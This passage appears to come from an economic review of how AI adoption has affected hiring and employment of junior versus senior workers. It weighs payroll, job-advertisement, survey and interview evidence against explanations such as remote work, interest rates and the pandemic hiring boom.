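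The amount of work in screening was also fixed, because a programme invites a set number of women however cheap reading becomes. A software company, by contrast, can always think of more to build, and AI tools produce pull requests that its experts have to check. At the company with 802 developers, the volume of review work had grown 3.1-fold, so AI would have had to do 68% of it to keep people's review workload the same. Human review became less common, but by much less than that.

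Klarna falls in between. AI took over most of its agents' chats, but the company then found that it needed people for more of the work than it had planned. Like the screening programmes, Klarna has published no figures that separate junior staff from experts, so it is unknown whether its most skilled agents were busier.

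## Employment and hiring records of junior and senior workers

In the United States, employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older people in those occupations has grown. Employers have mostly hired fewer juniors instead of dismissing the ones they had. It is much less clear how much of this change is due to AI. The exposed occupations also moved to remote work and did unusually well during the pandemic, and studies of several other countries find little effect on juniors in particular.

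### Young workers on US payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their August 2026 revision covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure and measure how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Base pay has hardly diverged either, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

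The gap opened through hiring. Since 2022, people of all ages have left their jobs less often, and among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. If firms were replacing juniors they already employed, we would expect departures to have fallen less in highly exposed occupations. In California, however, Hyman and co-authors, cited in the same paper, found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

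How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this data to score each occupation for automation and for assistance. For each standard deviation increase in the automation score, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, with little difference at older ages. Assistance had no clear link to employment growth among the young, but was linked to about 2 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

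This matches the models in which AI that does juniors' tasks affects hiring differently from AI that assists juniors. But the scores describe what Claude's users did, not what employers did, and they come from 2025 and later, after much of the decline. The occupations that score lowest on assistance also rarely appear in the conversations, so they are a poor benchmark for the effects of using AI to automate.

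### How much of the gap remains within firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young workers who are more and less exposed to AI at the same firm in the same month, because those in exposed occupations may have worked for firms that ran into trouble. In this comparison, a firm that shrinks equally across all occupations has no effect on the result.

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the relative decline at 16% by this method. The August 2026 revision puts it at about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the next fifth. Under the stricter sample rules of the original August 2025 version, the new estimate for the most exposed fifth is 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The within-firm estimates are sensitive to how the researchers matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, which is a problem because titles are missing for roughly 30% of the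 sample.

So the 16% figure is out of date, and much of the 19% shortfall may reflect differences between firms. AI could still be the cause, because the within-firm comparison would not show the effect if a firm used AI to cut hiring in all occupations.

Another reason for doubt is that payroll and survey data differ. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points and not statistically significant. The two sources have similar gaps for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. These sectors employ 24% of young workers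 in the survey but only 16% in the ADP sample.

Some of the discrepancy comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Tucker used other government records and found a pattern by age and industry in the same direction as ADP's. The decline therefore looks real in white-collar business, but applying the 19% figure to the whole economy would be a mistake.

### Firms that recruit people to introduce AI

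An exposure score can't show which firms use AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger look for firms that advertise for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched 199 million job advertisements for terms such as "LLM" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to identify which of the 603,000 matches were for such a role. By March 2025, 10,433 of 281,111 firms had posted at least one such advertisement. These adopters make up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the employment.

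Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms that adopted AI with other firms, using job ranks inferred from LinkedIn résumés. Junior employment followed the same path in both groups until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the other firms, mostly in occupations more exposed to AI. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and this trend did not change after 2022.

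After 2022, firms that adopted AI hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% drop in hiring, but they divide by average junior hiring across all firms, most of which are small and never adopted AI. An average adopter hires about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 27%. The smaller figure is also more consistent with the fall in employment. A net loss of 2.9 juniors per quarter adds up to about 17 after six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

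The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when only a small minority of these firms had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation, because leaving a post unfilled costs less than laying someone off later. Mentions of AI in earnings calls did rise steeply at that time. If this explanation is right and firms expected too much of AI, the jobs could come back.

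However, the researchers also align firms by the date of their first such advertisement. In that comparison, junior employment shows no significant change in the two years before the advertisement, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after two years. If firms had generally acted in anticipation, the fall should have started earlier. The two results are hard to reconcile unless a few early adopters account for most of the initial drop.

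### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations stays at 18 percentage points when they control for sensitivity to interest rates. US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. But they could explain the gap only if young workers in AI-exposed occupations were unusually sensitive to rates. The paper finds that the most rate-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

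Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect on office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested their adopters directly and found that, between 2015 and 2021, these firms did not cut junior jobs more than other firms after unexpected rate rises. Neither test involves rate rises as steep as those of 2022 and 2023, but together they make it unlikely that interest rates were the main cause.

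Another possibility is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected. Among young workers on ADP's payrolls, employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen 30. Reversing the pandemic gain accounts for only the first 13 points of that fall, and was complete by late 2022. A correction can overshoot, as hiring does in Friebel and colleagues' model, but to explain the other 17 points it would have had to continue for more than three years after the gain was erased. The decline also extends beyond the technology industry, where over-hiring was most notorious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate hardly changes when they exclude computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms.

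Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap more than any other control tested, from 18 points to 9, which is only marginally significant. Graduates may have learned less during the pandemic, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. The control can't separate these explanations. But exposed workers up to the age of 30 also fell behind in occupations that employ few graduates, so poorer university education can't fully explain the gap.

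### Remote work

The occupations in which AI can be used are largely those that can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, rank 683 occupations on both and find a correlation of 0.77. They argue that remote work makes juniors less attractive to employers because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. In a knowledge hierarchy, this would mean a higher helping cost. Even without AI, raising the helping cost from 0.25 to 0.30 when juniors are at knowledge level 0.6 lowers the span of control from 10 juniors per expert to 8.3.

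Lambert and Schindler use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they consider AI exposure and remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

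A study that left out remote work could mistake its effect for an effect of AI. Suppose remote work lowers the junior share by 2.5 points per standard deviation and AI has no effect. Because the correlation between AI exposure and remote work is 0.77, a study that measured only AI exposure would still find a fall of about 0.77 × 2.5 = 1.9 points. The same problem would apply to a study of remote work that left out AI.

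Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result. By 2025, each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.5 points in the junior share of hires, while remote work was associated with a rise of 0.6 points. They identified juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used job rank, and payroll records cover different people from online résumés. Because AI exposure and remote work overlap so much, these differences can determine which of the two is linked to the fall in junior hiring.

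Measurement error could also make remote work look like a better explanation than AI. Lambert and Schindler count how many advertisements offered remote work, while their AI score is a language model's estimate of which tasks AI could speed up. When two overlapping measures are used to explain the same outcome, the less accurate one usually appears to matter less. They simulated the problem and concluded that the AI score would have to be implausibly inaccurate for measurement error to explain their result. They also found that firms and regions that offered remote work in 2021–22 later shifted their hiring away from juniors. They could not run the equivalent test for AI, because no record of AI use exists on that scale.

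Even among jobs that people can't do at home, some of which are fairly exposed to AI (bank teller and receptionist, for example), young workers' employment grew more slowly where exposure was higher. This is the best evidence that remote work isn't the only cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger's study compares juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes anything that affects both equally. It can't rule out remote work as easily as interest rates, because remote work may harm juniors specifically. Firms that went remote were also more likely to adopt generative AI later, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite.

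### Whether the decline began too early

In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming observes that the junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Lambert and Schindler, whose chart he uses, date the break to late 2022. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, junior and senior employment began to diverge in mid-2022. If the decline began in early or mid-2022, something other than ChatGPT must have started it.

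Remote work and AI could both be responsible for the decline, one after the other. Deming suggests that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate, routine, machine-readable tasks, which made it easier for AI to take them over. If so, it may be a mistake to attribute the decline to only one of the two, since AI would have had less effect on offices that had never gone remote.

Some sceptics think AI was too weak to replace anyone until recently. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who claimed that before December 2025 AI couldn't do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. The payroll data give this view some support. The shortfall grew by 15 percentage points in the 32 months to July 2025, or 0.47 points a month, and by 4 points in the next 11 months, or 0.36 a month. AI improved greatly over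 this period, so if its ability had limited the replacement of juniors, the shortfall should have grown faster. A steady pace is easier to explain if firms reorganise slowly whatever AI can do, or if something other than AI is causing the shortfall.

### A slowdown that hits newcomers first

When employers stop hiring, people who don't yet have a job suffer most. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to an overall fall in job openings. It attributes a meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly for new graduates. This is only indirect evidence on whether AI is replacing workers, because openings for AI-related jobs don't show how many other jobs AI has taken over.

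Even without any effect from AI, a general slowdown could also produce a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, because exposed jobs more often require a degree and so recruit people later. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 people aged 22 to 25, of whom 25 turn 26 each year. The first hires all their replacements at 22 or later. In the second, half the replacements were hired as teenagers and turn 22 on the job. If both occupations cut hiring by a fifth, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 5 a year in the first and by 2.5 in the second. After two years, the first employs 90 and the second 95.

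Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this on people aged 18 to 21 and on jobs that don't require a degree, where the age of entry differs much less. They found a similar gap in both, although the younger group is small and its figures are volatile. A slowdown therefore probably explains much of why young people are struggling overall, but not why those in exposed occupations have fallen so far behind others of the same age.

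### Graduate unemployment

Fairlie and Wu examined US survey data for June, July and August 2026, when most new graduates start looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, which would likely rise if AI were shutting them out of work, did not jump relative to the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

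They then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, whom official statistics leave out. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but the rate still showed no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was linked to the availability of remote work.

This contradicts the payroll data less than it seems to. In a group of 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, split as in ADP's sample, 570 would be in the more exposed occupations and 430 in the others. An 11% fall in the first group and a 10% rise in the second leave about 507 and 473, or 980 in total. Employment in the exposed occupations is then 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, but total employment is down by only 2%, since a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop still counts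 as employed.

Most of the gap on ADP's payrolls had opened by July 2025, so several of the summers that Fairlie and Wu use as a baseline would already reflect any harm to graduates. Their result is good evidence against a sudden crisis in 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI has done no harm since 2022. Graduate unemployment did rise earlier, but Lambert and Schindler report that Emanuel and co-authors attribute 64% of the increase among young graduates since 2019 to remote work.

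### Denmark, Germany and wider comparisons

Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard linked representative surveys of AI use to administrative employment records and, as Lambert and Schindler report, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the effects at less than 1%. This seriously challenges the idea that exposure scores measure AI's impact, because the study measured actual use. But earnings and hours reveal little about people employers never hired, and the US studies find the change in hiring. Two years may also have been too short for effects to appear.

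Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, review evidence from several other places. In Germany, Arntz and co-authors found that employment of people aged 20 to 29 was lower where AI exposure was higher, but the association was not statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession. They consider the recession the main cause. Ando and co-authors studied job advertisements in 110 economies and found that those for exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. The OECD found no distinct decline in junior hiring after language models arrived.

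But the pattern also appears outside the United States. Lodefalk and co-authors found a decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Sweden, as Rost and Stephany also report. A British study described by Lambert and Schindler found that exposed firms cut mainly junior positions. In the 110-economy study, AI may have lowered demand for exposed work at every rank, which would be a real effect but not a seniority-biased one.

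The studies also differ in whom they count as junior and what they measure:

| Study | Who counts as junior | Measure of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22 to 25 | Exposure of the occupation | Employment |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Lowest two job ranks | Firm advertises for an AI integrator | Employment and hiring |
| Lambert and Schindler | Lowest two job ranks, or jobs asking for up to three years' experience | Exposure of the occupation | Junior share of hires and advertisements |
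| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | Mainly the date, with exposure as a further test | Unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers in general | Use reported in surveys | Earnings and hours |

Employment of young people can fall without any loss of junior jobs if employers fill those jobs with older people. The junior share of hires can also be misleading, because it falls if a firm hires more seniors and the same number of juniors as before.

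### Whether seniors gained

Senior workers have gained in absolute numbers as well as relative to juniors. On ADP's payrolls, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the four countries that Lambert and Schindler study, senior hires in the years after the break were 5% to 21% above their earlier average, while junior hires were down by 12% to 26%.

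The records are more consistent with AI substituting for juniors than with AI complementing seniors on any large scale. Growth in senior employment doesn't necessarily mean that AI raised the demand for seniors. In the same payroll data, older workers in the least exposed occupations did about as well as those in more exposed ones, and the sample includes only firms that survived, which tend to grow faster than the economy as a whole. At the AI adopters Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, senior employment was already rising before ChatGPT. The clearest sign of a gain due to AI is the 2 points of extra growth for workers aged 41 to 49 in occupations where people mostly use AI for assistance, which is small compared with the losses among the young.

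### What the remaining junior jobs demand

Employers can adapt to AI by advertising different jobs or by changing the tasks in the jobs they advertise. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) separate these responses in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, using about 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and estimate which ones AI could speed up substantially.

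Suppose half of all job advertisements are for analysts, who have 60% of their tasks exposed to AI, and half are for nurses, who have 20% exposed. Average exposure is 40%. If analysts' share of advertisements then falls to 40% and their exposure to 50%, the average falls to 32%. The shift in hiring away from analysts would alone lower the average by 4 points, and redesigning their work would alone lower it by 5. Together they lower it by 8 points rather than 9 because the redesigned job now makes up a smaller share of advertisements.

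Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline in exposure to AI since the third quarter of 2023 to changes in which jobs firms advertised, and 39% to changes in tasks within similar jobs. The mix of jobs advertised accounted for 71% of the decline among senior jobs, while junior jobs changed in both ways. However, average exposure partly recovered after 2023, so employers have not simply been removing everything AI can do. Senior advertisements also contained more exposed tasks than junior ones, so exposure alone is a poor explanation for why juniors lost more.

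Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks exposed to AI became less common in junior advertisements, but not in senior ones, at firms that adopted AI. The decline in junior advertisements is only marginally significant on its own, though the contrast with senior ones is somewhat clearer. They found no sign that tasks seniors used to do were moving into junior jobs.

Employers seem to want more from the juniors they still hire. Rost and Stephany describe a study by Westby and co-authors in which junior software vacancies declined relative to senior ones, while employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior vacancies that remained. Lambert and Schindler found that fewer advertisements are open to applicants with three years' experience or less, although they link this mainly to remote work.

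These findings are compatible, because a job can become more demanding without gaining any new tasks. As in the 100-task example, hard tasks make up a larger share of a junior's work once AI does the easiest ones. The employer may then ask for experience that workers would have gained in the old job.

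## Surveys of managers and studies inside firms

Managers say they would more readily use AI instead of a junior for standardised work than for work that needs judgement. Interviews inside firms fit this fairly well. AI has taken over routine coding, document review and basic accounting tasks, and many juniors who still have jobs now ask AI questions they used to ask senior colleagues. Employment records can't show either change. But the surveys mostly record intentions, and the interviews cover very few people.

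### What German managers say they would do

In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, about half of them in manufacturing and the rest in information technology, media and knowledge-intensive services. They asked each manager to imagine that their firm had a lasting need to get more done of the work that entry-level employees normally do. About half the managers, chosen at random, read that this work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. The others read that it required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely their firm would be to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

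The average rating for standardised work was 3.2, slightly in favour of AI. Making the work complex lowered it by 0.54 points to about 2.7, slightly against AI. Experience with AI was also correlated with higher ratings, though it may not have caused them. Managers whose firms used two more kinds of AI application gave ratings about 0.5 points higher.

About 8% of managers ticked "We already do this" for standardised work and 5% for complex work. This is the survey's closest measure of behaviour, and it suggests that few of these firms had yet replaced an entry-level hire with AI.

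Managers also rated human review of the AI's output as more important when the work was complex, but only by 0.15 points. The average rating for standardised work was already 4.3 out of 5, which left little room for an increase.

Before describing either scenario, the survey asked how AI would affect the firm's hiring over the next two years.

| | Fewer hires | No effect | More hires |
|---|---|---|---|
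| Entry-level workers | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Experienced workers | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase hiring of experienced workers, but managers expected it to reduce hiring of both experienced and junior workers, and of juniors more. The table shows percentages of firms, not jobs. The effect on jobs could be larger than these percentages suggest, because large firms were the most likely to expect cuts. In the information economy, 43% of large firms expected to hire fewer entry-level workers. The sample is also only about 12% of the firms that received the survey, and these may differ from the firms that didn't respond. Random assignment protects the comparison between simple and complex work from this problem, but not the percentages in the table.

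### Which explanation the answers support

Rost and Stephany consider four reasons why AI might lower demand for juniors.

| Possible reason | What it predicts | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes juniors more productive, so firms need fewer | Lower demand whether the work is simple or complex | No separate test |
| AI does the simple tasks that juniors did | Lower demand mainly for simple work | Supported |
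| Firms make junior jobs more demanding | Higher demand for juniors with skills usually expected of seniors | No direct test |
| Experienced workers supervise AI instead of juniors | More human review of complex work, and higher demand for experienced workers | More review, but lower expected hiring |

The experiment gives good evidence that the kind of task matters, as it would if AI were taking over simple tasks. But it can't rule out the productivity explanation, because a manager who planned to give existing juniors an AI assistant instead of hiring another junior could have given the same answer as one who planned to automate the work. If assistants help most with simple tasks, both plans would look more attractive for standardised work.

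The result is also consistent with junior jobs becoming more demanding, since managers were more inclined to hire a person for complex work. But the survey had no questions about whether managers would redesign jobs or who should review the AI's output. Managers who wanted "a human" to check it may have had a junior in mind, so the answers provide little evidence about whether AI makes experienced workers more valuable.

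### Whether managers blame AI for other cuts

A manager may blame AI for cuts that weak sales would have caused anyway. Rost and Stephany's figures allow a partial check, although they had not planned this analysis. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and which expected it to fall again, 42% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring and 41% expected it to reduce hiring of experienced workers. Among firms with neither steady decline nor steady growth, the shares were 29% and 23%. Some managers of shrinking firms may therefore be wrongly blaming AI, but struggling firms may also be quicker to use AI to save money.

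Shrinking firms explain little of the overall result. They make up only about a tenth of the sample, and leaving them out lowers the share of firms expecting fewer entry-level hires from 31% to 30%. About 40% of firms with steadily growing revenue expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, nearly the same share as among shrinking firms. Shrinking firms were also about equally likely to expect cuts for junior and experienced workers, so the gap between the two groups comes mainly from firms that were not in steady decline.

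### Software teams with and without juniors

Some software firms have already replaced juniors with seniors who use AI. Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). The engineers said that seniors using AI tools were taking over routine coding, early debugging and documentation from juniors. One start-up founder had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. The founder doubted that a junior could do anything better than an AI subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70).

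We would expect a few months without harm even if the decision were a mistake, because a shortage of experts appears only when the existing ones leave. The founder had learned the trade through the same routine work, and called the question of who will become the next senior a serious, unsolved problem. But as in Friebel and colleagues' model, a firm that can hire seniors from elsewhere has little reason to train its own.

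An engineer at a large electronics company, by contrast, said that juniors' work there had hardly changed, even though seniors could now do most junior tasks themselves. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work in large organisations. This is a guess based on very few firms, and the German survey casts some doubt on it, since large firms were the most likely to expect fewer junior hires.

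Yu and Moon also interviewed eight "juniors", but these were students and recent graduates who had not yet started work, so they could describe losing practice only at university. One got the same grade in two courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he relied less on ChatGPT.

Where firms keep their juniors, the juniors keep their tasks but take some of their questions to AI instead of to seniors. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Twelve described taking questions about how to write code to AI and asking seniors mainly about business rules, project conventions and system design. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, found something similar among juniors in the United States. Some asked colleagues less often but still needed people to explain undocumented decisions. The questions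 that now go to AI were probably the quick ones, so, as with the easy mammograms, seniors save less time than the drop in questions suggests.

It is less clear whether juniors learn less as a result. Most of the Brazilian participants thought learning with AI was shallower, but they also said they avoided AI for work they couldn't check. One who made an exception let AI write a business rule for a financial project, and the team had to undo the work after the client noticed an error. Feng and colleagues gave ten juniors a program with three bugs and an AI agent to help fix them. Five fixed all three. Afterwards, the juniors' average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5. A single task is unlikely to have changed their skill, so they may have become more realistic about it.

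### When seniors learn from juniors

New technology can also reverse who learns from whom. For *Inverted Apprenticeship*, Beane and Anthony (2024) observed urological surgeons and investment bankers who had to master new tools late in their careers. They had little time for formal training and were under pressure not to look like beginners, so they learned through their work with juniors. This protected their position, though some became much better with the technology than others. In most of the arrangements Beane and Anthony identified, the most junior people learned less.

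Ide and Talamàs cite this research on junior analysts losing contact with senior partners. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane argues that technology now separates novices from experts in millions of workplaces. But Beane's article with Anthony suggests that juniors can spend plenty of time with experts and still learn little if they spend it on what the experts need to know.

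The article concerns new technologies in general, and its research grants date from 2014 and 2015, so most of the fieldwork probably predates generative AI. The same situation could easily arise now. Law360's *AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds* reports that 74% of law firms surveyed named partners as the group least prepared to use AI, while 54% named associates and analysts as the most prepared.

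### Law and accounting

In law, routine tasks seem to have shifted to AI faster than jobs have. Legal Cheek (2026) describes interviews with 16 senior leaders at large commercial firms, where AI is taking over document review, due diligence and research that trainees and newly qualified lawyers used to do in large volumes. The Positive Group produced the study with researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere, according to Solicitors Journal's *New study warns of talent crisis*. The main concern is that firms will push juniors into higher-level work before they have developed the judgement it requires.

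If they are right, the German result is less reassuring for juniors than it looks. Complex work may protect juniors' jobs, but they may need to do simple work first to become good at complex work. But the study reports what leaders and researchers fear, and did not measure whether juniors had become worse lawyers.

Couture (2025) interviewed ten chief operating officers and found little change in the structure of large US law firms. One reason may be hourly billing, under which a firm that finishes work faster can lose revenue. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms’ Business Models*, which presents the study, estimates that at least 80% of fee arrangements use hourly billing. Firms may therefore have kept junior work even where AI could do it. They would have less reason to keep it if clients refused to pay for the hours. A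 law professor told Axios for *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that junior work has always served both billing and training. Losing that work would therefore put training at risk too.

Junior accountants told ICAEW (2026), a professional body for accountants, that AI had taken over basic tasks they used to do. They were more worried about missing foundational experience than about losing their jobs. But juniors can also lose tasks for reasons other than AI. NYSSCPA (2025), the society of accountants in New York State, describes interviews that the US audit regulator held with executives and partners at the largest audit firms. Managers and partners were increasingly doing work that junior staff used to do, a change linked to remote and hybrid working. A researcher who asked the same people only about AI might have attributed the whole change to AI.

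### Firms that still hire juniors

Britain's four largest accounting firms all cut their junior intake before announcing that they would keep hiring. HRreview's *Big Four accounting firms slash graduate hiring* reports that KPMG's intake fell from 1,399 to 942, Deloitte's from 1,700 to 1,400, EY's by 11% to 1,600 and PwC's by 6% to 1,500. HRreview attributes the cuts partly to AI, while ICAEW also points to offshoring and general cost-cutting.

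Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each planned to hire at least 1,000 juniors in 2026, according to ICAEW's *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026). This shows that the firms still want juniors, but it is weak evidence that hiring is recovering. KPMG would have to hire more than before to reach 1,000, but the other three could reach it while cutting their intake again.

Some employers argue that AI will give juniors more to do. *AI Won’t Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026), a Bloomberg Government column from inside a law firm, predicts that cheaper and better service will create more work for firms, including their most junior lawyers. As in the 100-task example, this depends on how much extra work clients want, and the author has an interest in attracting clients and recruits. Most law firms in the Law360 survey said they planned to use AI in 2026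 to support people's work, not to replace it, but that doesn't commit them to hiring the same number of people.

Changes to training are somewhat better evidence that a firm intends to keep developing juniors, because they cost money. ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026) describes Deloitte's plan to change its three-year audit training in England and Wales from September 2026 so that graduates progress faster. Marc Cooper, chief executive of the investment bank Solomon Partners, recommends simulations, case studies and direct access to senior bankers for juniors who no longer build every financial model themselves. Law-firm leaders interviewed for the National Law Review also see a need for more structured training, feedback and simulation.

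One of the Korean engineers in Yu and Moon's study works in a team that reserves easy tasks for newcomers. A new engineer might start by adding a missing full stop to a live product and taking the change through review and release. The tasks get larger, and eventually the team asks the newcomer to find and solve a problem. AI could add the full stop in seconds, but the newcomer would then miss the chance to learn how the team works.
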